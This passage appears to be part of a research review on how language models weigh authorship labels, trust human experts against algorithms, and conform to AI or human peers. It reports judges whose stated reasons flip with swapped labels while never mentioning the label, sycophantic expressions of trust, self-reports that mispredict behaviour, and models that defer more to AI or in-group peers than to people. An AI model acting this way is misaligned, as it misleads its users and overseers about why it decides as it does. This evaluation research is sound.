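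| Who chose | AI version's share, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

When the models judged, a true label lowered the AI version's share by almost 20 points, and a false label raised it by almost 15. All 13 models shifted more than people did. Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages as 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂, was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some people may have overlooked or doubted the labels, so the gap doesn't prove that people care less about authorship.

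The original labels named Queneau, a celebrated writer, and GPT-4, so the models might have been responding to fame. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with a label that favoured the AI, "written by an award-winning AI". The models shifted by similar amounts both times.

The result might also have been specific to GPT-4's writing. In a second study, GPT-4 and the other 13 models each wrote their own versions of all 30 exercises, then compared every model's versions with Queneau's, making 17,596 choices in total. They chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. Swapping the true labels therefore raised the AI versions' share by 25.8 points. For individual pairs of judge and writer, the change ranged from −6.7 to +70 points.

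Swapping the labels reversed the verdict in 32.5% of the paired judgments. Given the net shift of 25.8 points, about nine in ten of these reversals must have favoured the text labelled human.

The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. With true labels, they chose GPT-4's Cockney version 9 times out of 39, and some praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human version. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version 35 times out of 39, and Claude Sonnet 4 called the same phonetic spelling "nearly incomprehensible". Across the second study, when a judge discussed a formal rule under both sets of labels, the argument switched to the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons show how the models justified their verdicts but not what caused them.

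*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested a wider range of labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. The researchers swapped the two labels in each pair and measured how far the models' choices moved towards the label listed first in each row below.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
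|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 points | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over AI | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| AI over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that the models rank expert sources first, followed by human, AI and unknown sources. The preference for human over AI is clear for stories, but several of the other differences amount to three to seven pairs in a hundred. The expert label's top rank is based on one model and one set of questions, and the researchers never compared it directly with a human label. Dates could also influence choices more than authorship did. Dating one answer 2025 and the other 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points.

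### Choosing which source to cite

Labels can also affect which documents a model cites, as the results on search systems suggested. The three models in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* were GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each question they received a list of passages, only one of which contained the answer. Each passage carried a tag for human or AI authorship, and the researchers measured

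bias = precision with the answer passage tagged human and the rest AI − precision with the tags reversed

When people had written the answer passage and a model had written the rest, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations on one set of questions pointed to the right passage with true tags, and 44.8% with reversed tags. This is a bias of 15.1 points towards passages tagged as human-written. Over two sets of questions, the bias was 5 to 6 points for GPT-4, 8 to 11 for Mistral and 12 to 16 for Llama 3. The tags themselves must have caused it, because a bias of 3 to 15 points remained when all the passages came from people or all came from a model.

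The answers changed much less than the citations. In the same example, Llama 3 answered 79.0% of questions correctly with true tags and 76.2% with reversed ones. A model can apparently take a fact from a passage tagged as AI-written and cite a passage tagged as human-written. All three models the researchers tested date from 2023 and 2024.

### Rating one text at a time

When models score a single text, the penalty looks much smaller. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate their agreement with 4,800 statements that the same four models had written on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, such as with no source given or with the statement attributed to "a person", "an LLM" or a named model,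 for 192,000 ratings in total.

Compared with no label, the AI label lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok. The label "a person" lowered it slightly less. o3-mini agreed more when it saw either label, by 0.60 points for the AI label and 0.67 for the person label. Agreement was already mostly above 90%, which left little room for a label to raise it.

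Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, studied trust in medical advice. They took 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o, and showed both answers under both labels. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as credibility and reliability. Forty people each rated 12 answers, with these average results:

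| Who wrote the answer | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| A health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' answers, and trusted any answer less when it was labelled as AI-written. Even with an AI label, GPT-4o's answers scored higher than professionals' answers labelled as human-written. All eight models also rated GPT-4o's answers higher overall and gave higher ratings under the human label, though not every difference between labels was statistically significant.

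The same judge can therefore prefer AI text and penalise text labelled as AI-written. Because these two effects partly cancel out, an experiment that compares correctly labelled human and AI texts would measure only their net effect.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the author label with a meaningless one, "[TAG]". The models' ratings were then closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, which suggests that the AI label lowers trust more than the human label raises it.

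### Current models and a change of filename

The most recent test, *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), used a much subtler cue. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_ChatGPT" or "Document_from_Sergey".

In the larger of two studies, models from the same three developers each wrote texts for 30 briefs, including academic pieces, essays and reports. Every judge scored each of the 90 texts 12 times under each of eight filenames. The judges gave the same texts lower scores when the filename had an AI's name than when it had a human name, by 0.11 points for Sol, 0.12 for Sonnet and 0.13 for Argon. Sol and Argon gave lower scores under AI names on all 30 briefs, and Sonnet did so on 26.

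The true author made a bigger difference than the label. When the filename was neutral, Argon scored texts from its own model family 0.55 points higher than expected from its general strictness and the quality of the texts. Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, and Sonnet scored its own family's 0.28 points lower.

The other study used four texts that Popov had written without AI help: an article about Welsh chess, a teaching assignment, an exam answer and part of a book. Each judge scored each text 152 times under each of six filenames. The planned comparison was between the three AI names and the average of "Sergey" and the plain filename. The last two columns treat "Sergey" and the plain filename separately, using values calculated from the published estimates.

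| Judge | AI names against both | Against "Sergey" | Against the plain filename |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

On average, none of the three judges favoured AI names over the human name, "Sergey". Sonnet appears to favour AI names in the planned comparison, but it gave them the same average score as "Sergey" and marked down the file without a name.

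These averages hide large differences between documents. In the planned comparison, AI names raised Sonnet's score for the book excerpt by 0.23 points and lowered its score for the teaching assignment by 0.15. Popov describes such results by splitting each score into parts:

score = document's quality + label's average effect + label's effect on this document + noise

The persistent share of the bias is then

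Var(average effect) / (Var(average effect) + Var(document-specific effect))

For Sonnet on the human-written texts, the two effects had standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.22, so the share was 0.0121/(0.0121 + 0.0484), or about a fifth. On the AI-written texts, the share was 18% for Sonnet, 64% for Sol and 63% for Argon. If a developer subtracted the average penalty from Sonnet's scores, most of the label's influence would remain.

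The effect of a label can also depend on how the judge receives the document. When the filename and text were both in the prompt, Sonnet gave the exam answer 3.56 points with the plain filename and 4.25 with Claude's name. When a Claude model uploaded the same files for Sonnet to open, the scores were 4.77 and 4.49, so Claude's name lowered the score instead of raising it. This was an exploratory check on a single document, but it suggests that applying any of these figures to a different system is risky.

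A filename is also an ambiguous label, because "From Claude" could mean that Claude wrote, edited or passed on the document. A direct statement of authorship might have a stronger effect.

### How a tenth of a point can decide a choice

A penalty of 0.11 points out of 10 seems negligible next to a 34-point shift in choices, but the two may not be far apart. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored the same human-written document under the same filename repeatedly, 95% of its scores fell within about 0.3 points of the average, a standard deviation of roughly 0.15. Suppose it scores two equally good texts once each, and a label lowers the average score of one by 0.11. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2 = 0.21, so the text labelled human scores higher with probability

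Φ(0.11/0.21) ≈ 0.70

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A judge that always picked the higher score would choose the AI-labelled text 30% of the time. After a swap of labels it would choose the same text 70% of the time, a shift of 40 points.

The label can decide which text wins only because the texts are equally good. If one were a full point better, it would almost always win, whatever its label. The large shifts in the literary experiment may therefore reflect how evenly matched the passages were as much as how strongly the models respond to labels.

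### When the judge can check for itself

The clearest evidence against a general label bias comes from a test of reasoning. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person rated 32 comments from 1 to 5 under one of five conditions (human, AI, human with AI help, AI with human help, or no label).

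People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average when the label said "human", 3.37 when it said "human with AI assistance", 2.53 when it said "AI" and 2.40 when there was no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. People who saw the "human" or "human with AI assistance" label also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically. This is consistent with the eye-tracking data of Sun and colleagues, whose participants looked more at the answer itself when the label said AI.

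GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference in logic ratings between any two labels. The labels still had a small overall effect, but it did not depend on whether a comment contained a fallacy. The ratings also stayed stable when the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step or to act as experts.

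The task is a likely reason for this result. A reader can find a fallacy in the comment itself, but a health answer may contain errors that can't be detected from the text alone. Similarly, position bias nearly disappears when a model can work out the right answer. Newer models alone cannot explain the result, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also trusted health answers less when they were labelled as AI-written.

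One of Queneau's exercises seems to contradict this. It bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. People chose that version 39% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 18% when it was labelled as human-written. The models' rate rose from 29% to 64%, and some models praised the text for leaving out the letter. But language models read tokens instead of letters, and many count letters badly. They may have relied on the label because they could not check the rule.

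The fallacy study could also have missed a small effect. Its models scored one comment at a time on a five-point scale, which would make a penalty the size of Popov's hard to see. The finding does rule out a large bias like the one in people, whose ratings of fallacious comments differed by about 0.8 points depending on whether the comments were labelled as human or AI.

### Where the penalty might come from

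A label can lead a model to assess whether a claim suits its author instead of assessing the claim itself. Germani and Spitale showed this with authors' nationalities. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2 agreed 95% with a call for universal public healthcare by "a person" and 0% when that person came from the USA, because the proposal did not match the American system.

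These are extreme examples. The Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points on average across all topics, but by 24 points on international politics. An AI label could have a similar effect if a model associates AI writing with formulaic prose and the label makes it more likely to pick out formulaic features in the passage.

Sun and colleagues looked for traces of the label inside six open models. They measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction, and divided it by the length of each part of the prompt:

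label reliance = log(attention per token on the label / attention per token on the answer)

The value was positive for all six models, and higher for human labels than for AI labels. But the meaningless "[TAG]" often attracted the most attention, so the higher value for human labels does not mean that the models trusted them more. The researchers acknowledge that attention weights cannot establish what caused a rating.

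Their measure of uncertainty is easier to interpret. From the probabilities p(y) that a model gave to the five possible ratings, they calculated the entropy

E = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

A model that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 has an entropy of 0, and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 4 has an entropy of 0.69. Entropy was generally higher under AI labels, while the label "[TAG]" gave values similar to those under the human label. The word "AI" therefore seems to both lower the models' ratings and make them less certain.

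Haverals and Martin argue that models learn the penalty from people. The models' training text contains many complaints about machine writing, and later training rewards them for answers that human raters prefer. If those raters distrust AI labels, models may learn to distrust them too. The direction of the effect fits this account, since people also penalised text labelled as AI-written in the literary, medical and fallacy experiments.

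Models reacted more strongly than people to labels on literary passages and much less strongly to labels on fallacies, so they are not simply copying human reactions. They may also have learned an outdated view of the quality of AI text, rather than a prejudice against machines, because much of the writing about AI text describes older systems that wrote badly. Separating these explanations would require training otherwise identical models with and without that writing, which none of these studies did.

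### Is the penalty a mistake?

A judge that cannot fully check a text has some reason to consider its source, and the models could not know that the experimenters had assigned the labels arbitrarily. Rating a text somewhat lower when it is labelled as AI-written could therefore be a sensible guess about its quality.

The models' other judgments are evidence against that guess, and they contradict the expectation behind marking text down for being AI-written. Without labels, the models chose the AI-written literary passages about half the time or slightly more, and they rated GPT-4o's health answers above the professionals'.

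Those judgments cover only what a reader can see, and a fluent medical answer may contain an invented dosage. An AI label could be a fair warning of such errors, which is a good reason to trust AI-labelled health advice less. This reasoning doesn't apply to literary style, where everything that makes a passage good Cockney is on the page. Nor does it justify a wrong citation, because labelling an irrelevant passage as human-written doesn't put the answer in it.

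A fair discount based on the label should also not change how a judge describes the text. A judge could find a dialect convincing and still doubt the author. In the literary experiment, however, judges treated the same spelling as a merit under one label and a fault under the other. In all the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges' explanations never mentioned the label, so a user could not notice or dispute the discount.

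In a University of Zurich statement, Spitale concludes broadly that language models are "useful assistants, but never judges". The study's nationality results justify that caution for political topics, but the penalty for text labelled as AI-written was below one percentage point.

Popov suggests scrambling all metadata, including filenames, before a model judges a text. That is harder in the EU, where rules have required AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2026. If judge models penalise those marks, writers who disclose their use of AI are at a disadvantage to those who remove the marks or substitute a human name. In medicine, the same bias could lead a model to put more trust in poor advice that someone has falsely labelled as human-written.

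## Do models rely on the sources they say they trust?

Models often do not rely on the sources they say they trust. In 2024, models that rated human experts above algorithms then bet on the algorithms. Models from 2025 bet much better, but what they say about a source is still a poor predictor of how they use it. The tests come from research on people, whose stated trust also often fails to predict their behaviour.

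### Algorithm aversion in people

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to avoid a machine's judgement even when it is better than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied it in five experiments with about 2,400 people. Participants forecast how well business students would do, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The first experiment went as follows:

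1. The researchers told participants that a statistical model could make the same forecasts from the same data.
2. Some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, and a third group did both. The rest skipped this stage.
3. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

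People's errors were always larger than the model's, by 15% to 29% in forecasts about students and by 90% to 97% in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both human and model forecasts, 610 had seen the model do better. Even these 610 were generally less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, and the difference was clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

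People in these experiments became averse to the model in reaction to its mistakes. Before seeing any forecasts, they had more confidence in the model than in themselves. In the first experiment, seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own larger errors did not clearly change their confidence in themselves. People also had unrealistic expectations of the model. In one experiment, those with no experience of it expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six exactly right.

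People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports six experiments with more than 56,000 people, who trusted algorithms more with objective tasks, such as giving directions, than with subjective ones, such as hiring. In one experiment, people were less likely to click on an advertisement for dating advice when the advice came from an algorithm, but the source made no difference for financial advice.

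Some studies, including *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), find the opposite preference. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* suggests that the result depends on the task. People prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but see AI advice as equally good when they only evaluate it.

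A clear difference in stated trust may not show up in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but gave to charity in much the same way whether they received AI advice, human advice or none. Since advice made little difference to giving, the experiment had little chance of showing which kind had more influence.

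### Ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted both kinds of experiment for language models. In mid-2024 they tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

The ratings covered 26 tasks from the survey by Castelo and colleagues and one from Dietvorst and colleagues. Each model rated how much it would trust a human expert and "an algorithm" with each task, on a scale from 1 to 100, and repeated every rating 100 times. The expert was, for example, a pilot for flying a plane or a radio DJ for recommending music. The prompt did not say how good the expert or the algorithm was.

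All eight models rated the experts higher on average, by margins ranging from 5.1 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.7 for Llama 3 70B. Five models rated the expert higher on all 27 tasks, while people had done so on 77% of the original tasks. The models' gaps also tended to be larger on the tasks for which people most preferred a human, so the models may have learned this pattern from human writing.

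The comparison is a little unfair, because a pilot is a trained professional and "an algorithm" could be anything. When Bo and colleagues also described the machine as an expert, such as an autonomous driving algorithm, the gap shrank but did not disappear. When they called it an "LLM agent", the gap grew, so the models' stated trust in another language model was even lower than in an unspecified algorithm.

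When betting, the models favored the kind of source they had said they trusted less. For six of the tasks, the researchers showed each model ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, together with the true outcomes. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%. In one example prompt, the algorithm correctly predicts the outcomes for nine of ten heart patients, and the cardiologist for six. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on which source would get the next case right.

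The expert was the better source in half of the prompts and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that judged them by their records would have chosen each about equally often. But the models chose the algorithm 70% of the time when predicting students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. Their preference for the algorithm was weakest for heart disease, where they chose it 53% of the time, the cardiologist 35% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases.

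Bo and colleagues estimated the chance p that a model bets on the better source:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −0.78 + 2.04a + 1.52b + 0.58ab

Here a is 1 if the better source is the algorithm and 0 if it is the human, and b is 1 for the larger model in each family. For a smaller model and a better human, only the first term remains, so p = 31%. The smaller models therefore usually bet on an algorithm that was right half the time rather than on an expert who was right nine times in ten. When the algorithm was the better source, the smaller models chose correctly 78% of the time. The larger models usually recognised the better human, but less reliably than they recognised the better algorithm.

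Some individual models were exceptions. GPT-4 Turbo mostly identified the better source, whichever it was, and Llama 3.1 8B bet more or less at random. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, bet on the algorithm every time when predicting reoffending.

Some preference for algorithms is reasonable. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms were about 10% more accurate than human forecasters on average. But nine correct predictions against five is strong evidence. Someone who initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely should be about 97% sure that the source with nine is more accurate. To bet against that record, a model would need to start out almost certain that algorithms are better, and these models had just rated the human experts higher.

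The preference also came from how the sources were described, not from another feature of the prompt. When Bo and colleagues called both sources algorithms, labeled "A" and "B", the models showed no overall preference.

To compare ratings with bets, the researchers divided how often each model rated the human higher by how often it bet on the human. The ratio ranged from 1.3 (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 8.5 (Claude 3 Haiku), with a median of 2.6, so every model rated the human higher more often than it bet on the human. Only the betting prompts included a track record, but the track records favoured humans and algorithms equally, so they cannot explain why models that rated humans higher bet more often on algorithms.

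### The same tests on newer models

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The table shows how often models bet on the better source for a typical task, calculated from the published regressions.

| Models | Better source | Mid-2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human | 31% | 93% |
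| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
| Larger | Human | 68% | 96% |
| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | over 99% |

The newer models read the records well, and their remaining lean towards algorithms is weak and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). However, choosing between 90% and 50% accuracy is now too easy for the test to reveal much. If the records were closer, say 70% against 60%, a small preference could decide more of the bets, just as authorship labels matter most when two texts are equally good.

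The ratings changed even more. The average gap between the ratings of experts and algorithms was close to zero, and only GPT-5 showed a significant one, in favour of algorithms. Yet all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. This can happen if algorithms win more tasks but by smaller margins. For example, if a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other nine, the average gap is zero, but the algorithm wins two-thirds of the tasks. A survey could describe this model as neutral or as favouring algorithms, depending on which figure it used.

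The mismatch between ratings and bets has therefore reversed. All six newer models favor the human less often in their ratings than in their bets, although the difference is small for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout. This mismatch is less worrying than the old one, because a model may rate algorithms higher when it has no other information and still bet on the better record, as it should, when given the evidence. A model that always bets on the better record will choose the human half the time in this experiment, however it rates algorithms in general.

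Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and a friendlier public view of AI in the training data may explain the changes, but they tested neither explanation. They also did not repeat the bets with the machine described as a language model instead of "an algorithm", and models may treat each other differently.

### How much weight does a model give to advice?

Instead of betting on one source, a model can combine two. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave GPT-4 two numerical predictions per round, along with the true value and each predictor's performance in the previous round. GPT-4 made a final prediction and then said how much it trusted each predictor. The labels described the pair as two humans, two machine-learning models, one of each, or two unknown sources, and the researchers tested both orders.

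They measured reliance as weight on advice, the relative influence of each prediction on the final one:

weight of i = |prediction of j − final| / (|prediction of i − final| + |prediction of j − final|)

Suppose the human predicts 40, the machine predicts 60 and GPT-4's final prediction is 55. That is 15 away from the human's prediction and 5 away from the machine's, so the human's weight is 5/(15 + 5) = 25% and the machine's is 75%. The formula can mislead when the final prediction falls outside the range between the two. If GPT-4 had answered 70, the human's weight would still be 10/(30 + 10) = 25%, although GPT-4 would not have been averaging the two predictions.

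Labeling a predictor as human lowered its weight by 1.5 percentage points compared with an unknown source when both predictors made large errors, and by 1.2 points when both made small ones. When one predictor was worse than the other, the reduction was between 1.2 and 2.5 points. The machine label made almost no difference. These averages include pairs in which both predictors had the same label. The label can't change the average weight in such a pair, because the two weights always add up to 100%, so the effect was probably somewhat larger when one predictor was labeled human and the other machine. It still seems small compared with the preference in the 2024 bets.

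When both predictors made large errors, GPT-4 reduced the weight it gave a human by about 2.9 points for each extra 10 points of error in the previous round, and the weight it gave a machine by about 3.0 points. These estimates, from Feng and colleagues, do not support their conclusion that GPT-4 also penalizes human errors more severely than machine errors.

GPT-4's statements about trust only partly matched its behaviour. When a predictor had just made a large error, GPT-4 gave it a lower trust score and less weight. But the labels affected trust scores and weights differently. In the rounds with small errors, the machine label lowered a predictor's trust score by 1.4 points without reducing its weight. In the rounds with large errors, the human label reduced a predictor's weight without clearly lowering its trust score.

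### Questionnaires, games and persuasion

Bo and Feng studied trust in a source that the prompt describes. Buyl and colleagues instead studied trust between two copies of the same model in conversation, and compared 24 variants of small talk, scripted dialogue and instructions for building it. Their three measures worked as follows:

- **Questionnaire.** The partner asked 18 questions adapted from a psychological scale for close relationships, such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?". The model answered from 1 to 7.
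- **Investment games.** In one game, the partner offered to return up to five times whatever the model handed over. There were 12 games, each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.
- **Persuasion.** The partner argued against the model's usual answer to one of 434 disputed questions or 1,225 comparisons between politicians. The argument for each question stayed the same, so only the earlier conversation or instructions could change its effect.

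Different measures of trust can diverge widely. DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed after any of the trust-building methods. Small talk made it much easier to persuade, but the methods made it invest less money when the stakes were high. After small talk, GPT-4o expressed much more trust in its partner and became easier to persuade, but it invested about as much as before.

The models' trust also depended on how much money was at stake. When no attempt was made to build trust, Gemini's average score in the games fell from 58% of the maximum with $10 at stake to 33% with $100,000, while GPT-4o's fell only from 79% to 71%. The trust a model shows in a $10 game is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a large payment.

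To compare the three measures, Buyl and colleagues ranked the trust-building methods by their effect on each and calculated the correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical rankings give +1 and opposite rankings give −1. The rankings agreed closely within each kind of measure, such as between the two persuasion tests, but not across the three kinds. So a method that improves a model's answers about trust does not necessarily increase its reliance. The correlations do not show whether a model that expresses more trust than other models also relies on its partner more, because the researchers averaged the results over the three models before calculating them.

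Buyl and colleagues suspect that much of the stated trust is sycophancy, telling people what they seem to want to hear. The design makes this likely, because the partner itself asked whether it was dependable. The questions also assume a shared history. In one, the model had to say whether it felt secure because it knew that the partner would never let it down, which a few rounds of small talk could hardly establish.

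One of the instructions told the model only that it was talking to another LLM. Models trusted their partner clearly less with this instruction than with ones that described a relationship, such as a long collaboration, so the researchers conclude that models do not trust a partner more just because it is an AI. The evidence for this is limited, because no matching instruction said that the partner was a person and every model talked only to a copy of itself. Still, the result fits the low ratings that the 2024 models gave to an "LLM agent".

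### What can a survey of model attitudes measure?

A survey that asks models whom they trust measures only the trust they state, which can still be useful to know. Bo and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks ChatGPT whether to replace staff with automated tools. The model's stated opinion of algorithms could directly influence that decision. But if a medical system has to choose between a doctor's diagnosis and an algorithm's, surveying its opinions is a poor substitute for observing its choices.

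Models' self-reports are also poor guides to their behaviour on matters other than trust. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's reports about itself predicted its behaviour less well (0.24) than other models' reports about themselves did (0.35). Its answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself (0.28). Self-reports seem to describe how AI systems usually behave, with little information about how a particular model differs. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, higher self-report scores went with lower scores in behaviour.

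The trust models state can match their decisions when both respond to the same evidence. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, described people with high or low competence, kindness and integrity to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models then made decisions such as how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. Their assessments of the three traits predicted these decisions well, and better than people's assessments predicted people's own decisions. But the descriptions made each person's trustworthiness obvious, and a source's reliability is seldom so clear.

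The bets in Bo and colleagues' study and the games in Buyl and colleagues' study used imaginary money, so the models' choices were in effect statements about what they would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested preferences between tasks more strictly by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. An equivalent test of trust would give a model a real task and two sources, then check which source shaped the finished work. Asking the model about the same two sources in the same setting, as Feng and colleagues did, would show whether its statements give useful warning of which source it will rely on.

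## Do models go along with other AI systems more than with people?

In the most direct test so far, models gave up a correct answer somewhat more often when AI peers contradicted them than when human peers did. The difference almost disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Results from games with money are mixed, and older models tended to treat human partners better than AI ones.

### The conformity test

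In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on certain rounds they all named the same wrong line before the volunteer spoke. Volunteers went along with them on about 32% of those rounds. When one of Asch's helpers gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

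Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted this test for 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each trial had three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question alone. The researchers keep the question only if the answer is right.
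2. In a new conversation, the model sees the same question with the answers of seven other participants. All seven give the same wrong letter, without reasons.
3. The model answers again.

The measure is

conformity rate = trials in which the model adopts the majority's wrong answer / all trials with a readable answer

The researchers wrote the seven answers themselves, so every model faced the same pressure. Because the peers gave no arguments, persuasion played no part.

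To test the effect of identity, the researchers added a sentence to the model's instructions and a label to each peer's answer. In one version, they told the model that it was an AI assistant in a group study and that the others were either "AI assistants like you" or human participants. In another, they divided the participants into the model's own family and GPT models. In a third, they put the model in Group Blue and mentioned a Group Green, without explaining what the groups meant.

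| Who gave the wrong answer | Model switched, answering at once | Model switched, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Human participants | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

When models answered immediately, they followed a wrong majority 5.6 percentage points more often if its members were labelled as AI than if they were labelled as human (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 7.8). The AI label raised conformity by 4.2 points compared with no label, while the human label made no significant difference. Models may already have treated unlabelled "participants" in a study as people.

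Models gave in more often to a majority labelled as their own family than to unlabelled peers, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Soffer and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to Llama 3.2 3B, which gave in to unlabelled peers 40.8% of the time and less often under every label. Without it, the rise is 4.4 points and significant, but dropping a model after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion. The 9.5-point gap between the model's own family and GPT models is clear either way.

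### Favouring AI, or favouring one's own group?

The colours produced a gap of 12.2 points, more than twice the gap between AI and human peers. A meaningless division into "us" and "them" is therefore enough to change how often a model gives in, so the preference for AI peers may have little to do with their being AI. The phrase "like you" in the instructions also encouraged the model to side with the AI assistants.

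Models sharply discounted answers from the other colour group and from GPT models, but hardly discounted answers from people. Training that rewards models for taking human input seriously could explain this. But if that training simply taught them to defer to people, they should have followed the human majority most, which they did not.

Models may also expect an AI assistant to do better than a human volunteer on science and logic questions, in which case following it would be sensible. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that models rate their own reasoning above people's. It used a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, so a player who expects sharper opponents should choose a lower number. Expected ability cannot explain the effect of the colours, but it may contribute to the effect of the AI label.

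Models also respond to labels that have no bearing on the question, such as safety credentials when the task is a logic puzzle. Soffer and colleagues labelled peers who gave wrong answers as either having or lacking a credential (safety training or a safety audit), and told the model nothing about its own status. The model gave in 19.6% of the time when the peers were labelled as having the credential and 6.2% of the time when they were labelled as lacking it.

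When models reasoned before answering, their conformity to unlabelled peers halved, and the gap between AI and human peers shrank to 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes most identity effects, but that conclusion depends on comparing each group with unlabelled peers. When compared directly, the two colour groups still differed by 3.2 points and the two kinds of model family by 3.3, and both differences were statistically significant.

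### A single correct voice

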